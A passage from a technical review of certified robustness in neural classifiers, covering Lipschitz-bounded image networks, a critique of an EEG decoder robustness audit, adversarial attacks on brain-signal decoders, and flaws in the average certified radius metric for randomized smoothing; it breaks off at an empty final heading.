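The hard part is keeping a matrix orthogonal while training changes it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute each weight matrix from an unconstrained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This W reverses the part of its input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. It preserves the input's length for any V, so ordinary training can adjust V freely.

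*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) adjusts W directly, multiplying it by a small rotation at each training step. It approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series, which is accurate because the steps are small. To stop errors from building up, it replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the data.

A convolution applies one small filter at every position in an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. *LipNeXt* therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions, moving some channels by one position in each direction. It uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after the shift.

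A network built to have L = 1 can still have scores that barely differ, which makes its certified radii too small to be useful. It needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify a budget of 36/255. Tsuzuku and colleagues train for this margin by adding √2Lε to the score of every class except the true one, during training only, so the loss stays high until the true class leads by more than that amount. Later methods subtract a similar offset from the true class's score.

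Margins cannot grow indefinitely. If the classifier gives two inputs different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two radii add up to no more than the distance between the inputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that with an extremely large handicap, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but useless. Lai and colleagues argue that a bounded L also limits how well a network can fit its data, so pushing for a large margin on every training image uses the network's capacity poorly. Their loss function gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin, which leaves more capacity for the others.

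### Results on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen quickly. Cayley Large, a network from 2021, had 74.6% clean accuracy and 61.4% certified accuracy at 36/255. The table lists the results of Lai and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, with and without extra training images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
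|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (Lai and colleagues) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| *LipNeXt* | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| *LipNeXt* | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| *LipNeXt* | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The last row appears to be the best published result for this kind of certificate. Six months later, Chiron and colleagues reached 63.06% at 36/255, but they used a much smaller network and no generated images, and they were aiming for well-calibrated confidence.

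These budgets are small. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. At 108/255, the attacker can still change every value by only just under two steps. Between these two budgets, the certified accuracy of the largest *LipNeXt* model falls from 81.7% to 55.8%.

On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in a thousand classes, Hu and colleagues report 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 for a network with two billion parameters. They trained another network of the same size for a budget of 1, and it had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Training for the larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

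### The cost in clean accuracy

Chiron and colleagues measured this drawback more systematically by training one architecture on CIFAR-10 with L fixed at different values. Their result is consistent with the argument about rescaling because they fixed L before training, and the usual loss function depends on the absolute size of the scores. A network with a large L can reach a low loss with its decision boundary very close to the training images, while a network with a small L has to keep the boundary further away.

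| L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

(The attack's budget is about 3.5 times the certified one, so an attacked accuracy below the certified accuracy is no contradiction.)

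Reducing L from 128 to 4 lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points and raises certified accuracy from almost nothing to 62%. Reducing it further to 1 lowers both. An unconstrained network had 92.95% clean accuracy but 0.28% under the attack. A network trained against PGD had 86.99% clean accuracy and 61.88% under the attack. Its accuracy under attack was higher than that of every Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison, but it has no certificates.

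In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function. The architecture can thus fit the task well. It can also fit the training images robustly, since one of their 1-Lipschitz networks had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training set even at a budget of 1. That robustness didn't carry over to new images.

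They attribute this mainly to a shortage of data, and they construct a family of problems where the shortage is extreme. Each input has many values of 1 or −1, which determine the label through an arbitrary rule, and one tiny value whose sign also reveals the label. A classifier that reads the tiny value is always right, but a small perturbation erases that sign. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of values. With too few examples, any learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

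CIFAR-10 images carry some of their class information in faint signals. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. A classifier with sizeable certified radii can make little use of such faint signals. Doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

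The *LipNeXt* results fit this explanation. For the network with 256 million parameters, generated images raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 6 points. Hu and colleagues found that without these images, making the network still larger improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. The largest network reached 92.7% clean accuracy, about the same as Chiron and colleagues got from an unconstrained ResNet-18, which is far smaller and was trained without the extra images. At this small perturbation budget, more data and a larger network therefore seem able to make up much of the loss in clean accuracy.

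### The gap between certificates and attacks

Chiron and colleagues used different budgets for certifying and attacking, so their results only bound the gap between certified and attacked accuracy at 36/255. Accuracy under attack at 36/255 cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it should be no lower than accuracy under attack at 0.5, since the attacker has less room. The gap is therefore at most 7.3 points for L = 1 and at least 32 points for L = 128. By the same reasoning, the gap for the largest *LipNeXt* is at most 11 points.

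The network with L = 128 shows that a missing certificate is weak evidence that an image has an adversarial example. At a budget of 36/255, an image needs a margin of about 25.6 to be certified, and fewer than 1% of test images are correctly classified with a margin that large. Yet almost a third of the test images withstood AutoAttack, a strong attack, at 3.5 times that budget. Some of them may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

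*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares certificates with attacks for Lipschitz-bounded networks that label every pixel of an image. The researchers ran three attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy widened as the perturbation budget grew, for which they give three reasons. First, their Lipschitz bounds are tight for small budgets, but larger budgets require networks that are more robust and less accurate. Second, the worst-case output changes assumed by the certificate become harder to produce. Third, the attacks may miss the worst perturbation, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks rather than loose certificates.

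## The EEG decoder experiment

Bindra's paper audits brain-signal models in three ways. Its verification audit runs both the output-sensitivity check and the margin certificate on the same small network under PGD attack. The output-sensitivity check passed, but the margin certificate certified none of the trials. The paper's headline, that certificates pass while accuracy collapses, therefore applies only to the output-sensitivity check.

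### The task and the decoders

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Bindra used a public dataset, BCI Competition IV 2a, in which nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue while 22 electrodes sampled the voltages 250 times a second. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) describes the same data as two sessions per person, each with 288 trials, 72 for each movement. A decoder has to identify the imagined movement from about four seconds of signal, and guessing gets 25% right.

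Bindra trained decoders on each person's training session and tested them on that person's evaluation session. This is harder than splitting a single session, because EEG signals drift from one recording to the next. There were three kinds of decoder:

- EEGNet is a convolutional network, here with only 2,484 parameters.
- CSP+LDA is an older pipeline. Common spatial patterns (CSP) finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal power differs most between the movements, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then separates the classes with flat boundaries. Bindra's version used 16 such features from the 8–30 Hz band.
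- FBCSP+LDA does the same in eight narrower frequency bands between 4 and 38 Hz, which gives 128 features.

Clean accuracy averaged 59.4% for EEGNet, 58.6% for CSP+LDA and 61.7% for FBCSP+LDA. It varied a lot from person to person, with standard deviations of 13 to 17 points.

As a control, Bindra shuffled the training labels but not the test labels. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, near chance, so the real decoders had learned something about the movements, and their accuracy did not come from a flaw in how the data were loaded or split. The control is irrelevant to the output-sensitivity check, which any network passes.

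### The attack and the two checks

PGD ran for 40 steps from 2 starting points, with budgets from 0 to 1.0. For the certificates, Bindra computed L by multiplying the bounds of the layers, with a conservative factor for each batch normalization. At each budget, Bindra recorded whether the scores moved by no more than Lε, which any valid L guarantees. Bindra also recorded certified accuracy, the share of trials that the decoder got right with a margin above √2Lε.

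| ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA | EEGNet: movement within Lε? | EEGNet: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% | | |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 52.1% | 56.4% | yes | 0% |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 45.3% | 52.3% | yes | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.1% | 37.3% | yes | 0% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 6.8% | 18.3% | yes | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% | yes | 0% |

(The accuracies under attack are the mean clean accuracies minus the mean falls that Bindra reports.)

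At ε = 0.25, EEGNet lost 25.7 percentage points of accuracy (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 29.6), CSP+LDA lost 33.5 (30.2 to 36.8), and FBCSP+LDA lost 24.4 (21.2 to 27.4). At ε = 1.0, the losses were 56.4, 58.3 and 59.0 points, which left almost no accuracy. From ε = 0.5 on, all three decoders did worse than guessing, which is possible because the attack uses each trial's correct label to push the trial away from it.

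Bindra also gives a p-value of 0.002 for each fall at 0.25. The test flips the signs of the nine people's falls in all 512 possible ways and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. The smallest p-value it can return is 1 in 512, or about 0.002, and that requires accuracy to have fallen for all nine people. This is less impressive than it looks, since an attack built to lower accuracy is unlikely to raise anyone's. The confidence intervals are more useful, but like the p-values, they describe only the fall in accuracy and don't test the certificate.

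### How to read a pass and a zero

Bindra defines "verification insufficiency" as a certificate holding while the task-level property, such as keeping the correct class, fails. The output-sensitivity check fits this definition at every nonzero budget. The margin certificate does not fit it, because that certificate never held. If the decision to deploy EEGNet had depended on the margin certificate, deployment would have been blocked at every budget in the table.

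The paper is fairly open about this. It calls the result "a gap, not a contradiction" and reports the zero beside the pass, though the abstract mentions only the pass. Its explanation is less convincing. Bindra attributes the gap partly to L being loose, but that can explain only the zero, because the output-sensitivity check passes even with an exact L.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, which limits how many trials a tighter margin certificate could have approved. At ε = 1.0, even a perfect certifier could have approved at most 3.0% of trials, so nearly all the refusals there were correct. At ε = 0.05, the limit is 53.7%. About nine in ten of the trials that EEGNet classified correctly before the attack survived it at that budget, but nobody knows how many of them are truly robust. A certificate that approves no trials at either budget is safe, but it doesn't help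 distinguish the two cases.

The paper does not state the value of L, but the zero at ε = 0.05 implies that no correctly classified trial had a margin above √2 × 0.05 × L, or about 0.07L. L was therefore at least 14 times the largest margin among those trials. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of that ratio comes from looseness in the bound L and how much from real steepness in the decoder.

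Bindra calls the verification gap "architecture-independent" because it persists across EEGNet, CSP+LDA and FBCSP+LDA. That fairly describes the loss of accuracy in these three decoders on one dataset, but it can't apply to the passing certificate. As the results section acknowledges, Bindra attacked the two classical decoders without certifying them. Certifying them the same way might not be possible. CSP pipelines usually take the logarithm of each filtered signal's power, and the slope of a logarithm grows without limit as the power approaches zero, so such a pipeline has no finite global L.

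### Which norm?

The paper doesn't state the norm of the PGD ball either. It mentions ℓ2 only for a separate probe, which measured how far the scores moved under random perturbations on 16 trials. The omission matters a lot because an EEG trial contains many values.

In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked EEGNet on the same dataset with the same split between sessions, and they do state their norm. Each of their trials has 22 channels of 1,125 samples, or 24,750 values. The square root of 24,750 is about 157, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows changes of ℓ2 size up to about 157ε. A standardized trial of this length also has an ℓ2 size of about 157. If Bindra's ball was ℓ2, the attacker could therefore change the signal by only about one part in 600 with a budget of 0.25. If the ball was ℓ∞, the attacker could shift every value by a quarter of a standard deviation.

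The ℓ2 reading fits much better. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 on standardized input, and EEGNet's accuracy fell 34.6 points, from 57.4% to 22.8%. Bindra's smallest nonzero budget is ten times as large, yet EEGNet lost only 5.7 points. That would be very odd if both were ℓ∞ budgets. If Bindra's budgets are ℓ2, the two results agree. The *AERIAL* attack has an ℓ2 size of up to 0.79, so an ℓ2 attacker allowed 0.79 should do at least as much damage, and Bindra's EEGNet lost 42.3 points at 0.5 and 56.4 at 1.0. The two teams trained and preprocessed differently, so this evidence is strong but circumstantial.

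The result that no trials were certified holds whether the attack used an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ ball. The √2Lε condition is correct for an ℓ2 ball. For an ℓ∞ ball with an ℓ2 bound, it would be too lenient by a factor of up to 157, but a trial that fails a lenient test also fails the correct one. The passing check on the scores depends more on the choice of norm. If the norms were mismatched, no theorem would have guaranteed that the scores stay within Lε, and the check would have passed only because L was so loose.

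### Noise, dropped channels and what comes before the decoder

Bindra also tested EEGNet without an attacker, using disturbances like those a worn electrode or a restless user might cause. At the strongest settings, accuracy fell about as much as it did under PGD at 0.25.

| Disturbance | Setting | Fall in accuracy (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-beta noise | 0.50 | 31.9 | 71.7% |
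| Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 30.9 | 69.3% |
| Amplitude scaling | 0.50 | 29.6 | 64.2% |
| Channel dropout | 0.50 | 28.7 | 64.7% |
| Channel dropout | 0.25 | 24.5 | 60.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 16.2 | 46.7% |
| Channel dropout | 0.10 | 15.6 | 42.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 2.7 | 16.2% |
| Shift in time | 32 | 1.7 | 12.5% |

(High-beta noise is noise confined to one of the faster EEG frequency bands.)

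The last column is more worrying for a user. Under mild Gaussian noise, accuracy fell by 2.7 points, but one prediction in six changed. The drop in accuracy was smaller because many predictions changed from one wrong answer to another or from wrong to right.

Gaussian noise lowers accuracy about as much as PGD does, but the noise is much larger. If the Gaussian setting is the standard deviation, a setting of 0.50 adds noise with an ℓ2 size of roughly 80, about 300 times the PGD budget of 0.25. Most individual values would also move by more than 0.25, so the noise lies outside the PGD ball whether the budget is measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. EEGNet therefore tolerates random noise hundreds of times larger than the perturbations PGD finds, and even a tight certificate for the PGD ball would not have covered this noise.

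Another limitation Bindra notes is that the experiment added disturbances after filtering and standardization, whereas real noise enters at the electrode and passes through every processing step. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) show how much this can matter. They tested EEG seizure detectors, including an EEGNet, by applying noise and electrode faults to the recording before the detector's own preprocessing. Slow noise of 200 microvolts, which a drying electrode might produce, cut the share of seizures their EEGNet detected from 58% to 3%.

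The cause was the standardization. The detector divides each channel by its standard deviation, which the slow noise increases, so the brain signal reached the network at about 15% of its usual size in the recordings they examined. False alarms almost vanished too, so staff on a hospital ward would have noticed only fewer alarms. A test that adds noise after standardization can't reproduce this effect. Bindra's amplitude scaling comes closest because it also shrinks the signal that reaches the network, and halving the amplitude caused a 29.6-point drop.

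### Other attacks on EEG decoders

This fragility was already known. Zhang and Wu reported in 2019 that small perturbations mislead convolutional EEG classifiers, and *SAFE* (2026) credits Zhang with the discovery. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues also used small perturbations to mislead brain–computer spellers, which let a person type using brain signals.

Every decoder in these experiments loses accuracy under attack, but the recent work shows that the size of the loss depends heavily on the architecture. In *AERIAL*, EEGNet and a second convolutional network, ShallowConvNet, had almost the same clean accuracy, but under the same attack ShallowConvNet kept 42.4% and EEGNet 22.8%. Rehman and Shafique also checked in a pilot that their attack had converged, and 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD gave the same average. Compressing the networks did not protect them. One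 heavily pruned EEGNet lost only 2 points under attack, but its clean accuracy was just 26%, so it had little to lose.

Keeping a decoder private hides the gradients that PGD needs, but this helps only in some cases. Cong and colleagues tested it with public EEG encoders, large pretrained networks that others adapt to their own tasks. The attacker saw only the public encoder and 20 labelled trials per class. On the imagined-movement data, a single gradient step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 cut one fine-tuned decoder's accuracy from 58.3% to 9.7%, while Gaussian noise left it at 58.1%. Another decoder, built on a general-purpose encoder, fell only from 53.7% to 46.8%.

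The main empirical defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) notes that this usually lowers accuracy on clean signals. To address this, *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) first transforms each person's recordings so that their average covariance between electrodes is the same for everyone, then trains against attacks. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report that their own small network withstands gradient attacks better than EEGNet does. These defences may well work, but none has a proof of robustness.

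*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) uses the language of verification to describe a monitor that halts a robot when the brain signal looks unreliable. Kim and Parker Jones tested it on the same nine people and report "safety rates" of 94–97% with decoders that are right only 27–46% of the time. The rate counts correct decisions to halt or proceed, so a monitor that always halted would score 73% with the weakest decoder. The monitor does not certify a radius, and the study does not cover attacks.

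### Certified EEG decoders

Some EEG networks use Lipschitz constraints, mostly as a training aid. *REST* (2020), a network for sleep monitoring, adds a penalty that pushes each layer's operator norm towards 1. The penalty encourages a small L but doesn't set its value. *LEL* (2025), an emotion decoder, describes its Lipschitz constraints as giving "formal stability guarantees" because they limit how fast the output changes. The same property explains why Bindra's check passed.

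Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, come much closer to a certified EEG decoder. For each of 23 epilepsy patients, they trained a small convolutional network that decides from two pairs of electrodes whether a stretch of signal contains a seizure. Relaxed verifiers make overestimates that accumulate from layer to layer. To reduce this accumulation, Baninajjar and colleagues modify the trained network one layer at a time, solving a linear program that drives as many weights as possible to zero without changing any prediction on a validation set.

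The verifiers then proved robustness for up to 24 times as many samples as before, at ℓ∞ budgets between 0.0001 and 0.01. Average accuracy fell modestly, from 85.7% to 82.5%. The ratio makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the verifiers could prove robustness for very few samples on the original networks. In the same paper's tests on handwritten digits, for example, the share of verified samples for one network rose from 0.5% to 22%. Still, these are proofs about decisions on real EEG data. The task is easier than Bindra's, with two classes instead of four and about a twelfth as many input values.

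For the imagined-movement decoders, Bindra proposes replacing the global L with local estimates near the data, then repeating the PGD and noise tests to see whether the certified fraction rises above zero. The local values would have to be proven bounds, not sampled estimates. EEGNet is a promising candidate because it is small and its first two convolutions have no activation function between them. A certifier can therefore merge them into one linear map and take a single norm, which tightens the bound somewhat before any local method is applied.

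Bindra's noise test suggests that randomized smoothing might give a nonzero result sooner. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) already applies smoothing to time series. If the Gaussian setting of 0.10 is the standard deviation σ, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 requires the winning class to get about 69% of the noisy votes, so noise can change the prediction at most 31% of the time. On average, noise changed 16.2% of predictions, so at most 52% of trials can exceed that limit. EEGNet was right on 59.4% of trials. Even if every trial over the limit were among those, about 7% of all trials would still be both correct and certifiable.

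That is a worst case, and the true figure is probably much higher, because unstable predictions tend to be the wrong ones. The certificate would cover the smoothed decoder, not EEGNet itself.

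## Stable predictions that are wrong

The margin certificate approved none of the EEG trials, so nobody could have mistaken an approval for a correct answer. That mistake is possible when a certifier does approve inputs, because the margin is the lead of the predicted class, even if that class is wrong. The earlier network, with L = 1 and scores of 3 and 1, had a certified radius of about 1.41. If the 3 belongs to "cat" and the photograph shows a dog, the radius is still 1.41, and no smaller perturbation can correct the answer.

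Smoothing also certifies predictions without using the true label. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues takes only a base classifier, an input, a noise level, two sample sizes and an allowed chance of error.

### The constant classifier

Suppose a classifier gives the first of ten classes a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0, whatever the input. Its scores never change, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and any positive L is a valid bound. The margin is always 1, so the certified radius grows without limit as L approaches 0. On a test set with equal numbers from each class, this classifier is right 10% of the time, the same as random guessing.

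Attacks don't lower that figure, so clean, attacked, robust and certified accuracy are all 10%. A developer could truthfully report that every prediction has a certificate at every radius and that no attack lowers the classifier's accuracy. A fall in accuracy, such as EEGNet's 25.7 points, is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, since a useless classifier can have a fall of zero.

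With smoothing, only the number of noisy copies limits the radius. The base classifier gives the same answer on every copy, but a finite sample can't prove that this answer's true share of the vote is 100%. Cohen and colleagues explain that if all n copies agree and the allowed chance of error is α, the best lower bound on the share is α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, that gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Reaching 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

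Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of size ε at an input may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one. A constant classifier is enough to prove this, since it has the same certificate on every input but is right on only some of them. The theorem isn't deep, and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already warned that a prediction can be highly robust and consistently incorrect. Cullen and colleagues criticize how researchers describe certificates. Papers often call the radius the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example, but it is a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. The two descriptions agree only if the original prediction is already known to be right.

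The theorem shows that a wrong answer can be certified, but not how often this happens. A certificate could still be good evidence of a correct answer if wrong answers were rarely certified.

### What the label repairs

Certified accuracy excludes stable but wrong predictions by counting only certificates for correct predictions on labelled test data. For a margin certificate, an evaluator can check correctness and robustness together by measuring the margin from the true class instead of the predicted one. The margin is then negative for every wrong prediction, so no wrong prediction can pass. The constant classifier is certified on 100% of inputs, but its certified accuracy is 10%.

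Nobody can certify that a deployed classifier's prediction for a single input is correct, because the classifier is being used to find that input's label. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the ground truth at the moment of prediction, and that no current method is close to doing this.

An operator can still use a test set to estimate how often certified answers are right. In the earlier table of ten made-up inputs, certified accuracy was 40%, but four of the five certified answers, or 80%, were right. If later inputs resemble the test set, the operator can expect about 80% of certified answers to be right, without knowing which ones. This rate can't be calculated from certified accuracy alone, so an evaluator also has to report the total number of certificates.

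The repair has a limit even on labelled data, because evaluators apply the label of x to all its neighbours. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that this practice checks whether nearby predictions agree with the prediction at x, not whether they are correct. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that every notion of robustness assumes that the neighbours share the true label of x.

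### The average certified radius

Certified accuracy depends on the chosen radius, so researchers often compare smoothing methods by a single number, usually the average certified radius (ACR). ACR is the mean certified radius over a test set, with every wrong prediction counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a constant classifier can still get a high ACR, even though the score uses the labels.

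Their theorem says that for any number M, a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an ACR above M. The proof has three steps:

1. With K classes, at least one class makes up 1/K or more of the test set. Let the classifier always predict that class.
2. On those inputs all N noisy copies get the right answer, so each input has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The ACR is therefore at least 1/K of that.
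3. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit, so a large enough N takes the ACR past M.

Solving for N gives N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down, which doesn't affect the argument.)

The number of copies the theorem requires can be very large. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 copies of each image, a constant classifier would have an ACR of about 0.19, while the best trained classifier in the paper has 0.76. To beat that, the constant classifier would need more than 10⁵² copies of each image, which is not feasible.

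With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class test set, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The first always predicts the same class, so it is right half the time. The second gives the correct class 90% of the noisy votes on every input, so its majority vote is always right.

| Noisy copies (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes on every input |
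|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 50 copies, the constant classifier's unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 87% on its share, and so a radius of 1.13 on half the inputs and zero on the rest. The second classifier's lower bound is only about 71%, which gives a radius of 0.544 on every input. The constant classifier therefore scores higher at 50 copies. The second classifier scores higher at 100, but the constant classifier leads again at 200 and stays ahead, because its radius keeps growing with more copies while the other's can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the second about 1.3.

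Certified accuracy is much easier to interpret here. With 50 copies and at a radius of 0.5, it is 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other. At a radius of 1, the figures are 50% and 0%. Which classifier is better depends on how large the perturbations are, and the average doesn't show this.

### Why easy inputs dominate the average

The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which is fairly flat in the middle and very steep near 1. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. Ignoring sampling error, the radius is 2.33σ at p_A = 0.99 and 3.09σ at p_A = 0.999, so correcting the classifier on 9 more copies in every 1,000 adds about 0.76σ. An input that starts at p_A = 0 has to reach about 0.76, or 760 more correct copies in every 1,000, to gain nearly as much. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing, because the usual formula gives no certificate when p_A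 is below 0.5.

Near p_A = 0.5, one extra percentage point adds about 0.025σ to the radius. According to Sun and colleagues, the radius grows hundreds of times faster near p_A = 1, at more than 1,000σ per unit of p_A. A method can therefore raise its ACR a lot by working on images that the classifier already gets right almost every time, though they add that the faster growth doesn't make the last fraction of a percent easy to obtain.

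Researchers had reason to pursue a high average certified radius (ACR), because it could support a claim to the best results so far. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based that claim on ACR even though they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

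To find out what this did to hard inputs, they compared the newer published training methods with Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods produced more images with p_A near 1, but also more with p_A near 0. At σ = 0.5, an easy image affected the network's weights 0.45 times as much as a hard one under Gaussian training, but 4.28 times as much under CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR.

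Then they tried to raise ACR on purpose by neglecting hard images. They started from Gaussian training, discarded the images with a low p_A partway through, sampled the easiest remaining images more often, and searched for noise that still fooled the network on them. This gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, a simplified version recovered between 85% and 97% of the gain that the best published method had made over Gaussian training. The results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 were:

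| Training | ACR | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The last method is 9.4 points less accurate than Gaussian training but has a much higher score. The table also shows real gains, since certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 has tripled, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. Discarding images is not the main cause of the lost accuracy at this noise level. Used alone, discarding left accuracy at 68.4%, while the search for harder noise alone lowered it to 63.4%. At σ = 1, discarding alone lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

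They propose instead publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 copies per input. One classifier then counts as better than another only if it has more inputs with p_A above the threshold at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, and often neither does. At σ = 0.5, their own high-scoring classifier is the worst of those they compared for thresholds below 0.75.

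The distribution also lets a user calculate certified accuracy for a smaller sampling budget without rerunning the network. If a small device can process only 100 copies per input, with σ = 1 and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. The classifier reaches this on 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies and a stricter α. For comparisons at a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, whichever noise level achieves it.

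### Certified accuracy class by class

Sun and colleagues remark that a face-recognition model could have a high ACR and still fail every time on certain difficult faces. Certified accuracy can hide such failures too, because it is also an average over the test set. In the two-class example, the constant classifier's 50% certified accuracy is the average of 100% on one class and 0% on the other.

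Trained classifiers show a milder version of the same pattern. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, both overall and for the worst of the ten classes. These are its results at σ = 0.5 for two existing smoothed classifiers, one trained on noisy images and the other on noisy images with adversarial perturbations.

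| Radius | Noise: overall | Noise: worst class | Noise and attacks: overall | Noise and attacks: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.6% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% | 45.4% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 31.0% | 2% |

As the radius grows from 0.12 to 1.0, the first classifier loses about three fifths of its overall certified accuracy, but its worst class loses nearly all of its certified accuracy. The second classifier, which adds attacks to the training, has 7.6 points more overall certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 but is no better on the worst class. A reader who saw only the overall figures would think it was clearly better at large radii.

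The class figures are rough because the test used only 50 images per class, so each image changes a class's figure by two percentage points. Picking the lowest of ten noisy figures also exaggerates the gap. If every class really had a certified accuracy of 41.4%, the lowest of the ten would still be about 31% on average, but chance can't plausibly account for a figure as low as 14%.

Jin and colleagues try to narrow the gap with a training penalty based on the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. They prove that the matrix's largest eigenvalue helps bound the error of the worst class, so the penalty reduces that eigenvalue. For the first classifier, the worst class rose from 14% to 20% at a radius of 0.5 and from 2% to 4% at 1.0, with almost no change overall. The gains were three images and one image, respectively, but worst-class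 results improved or held steady in nearly every setting they tried.

Other smoothed classifiers show the same unevenness. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that smoothing on CIFAR-10 left high certified errors for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships, much as ordinary adversarial training did. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that accuracy became more unequal between classes as the noise increased, until at σ = 0.5 more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy. The worst class in the table above kept 36% at the smallest radius with the same σ, so the noise level alone can't explain those zeros. The base network and its training evidently matter a great deal.

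### How often wrong predictions earn certificates

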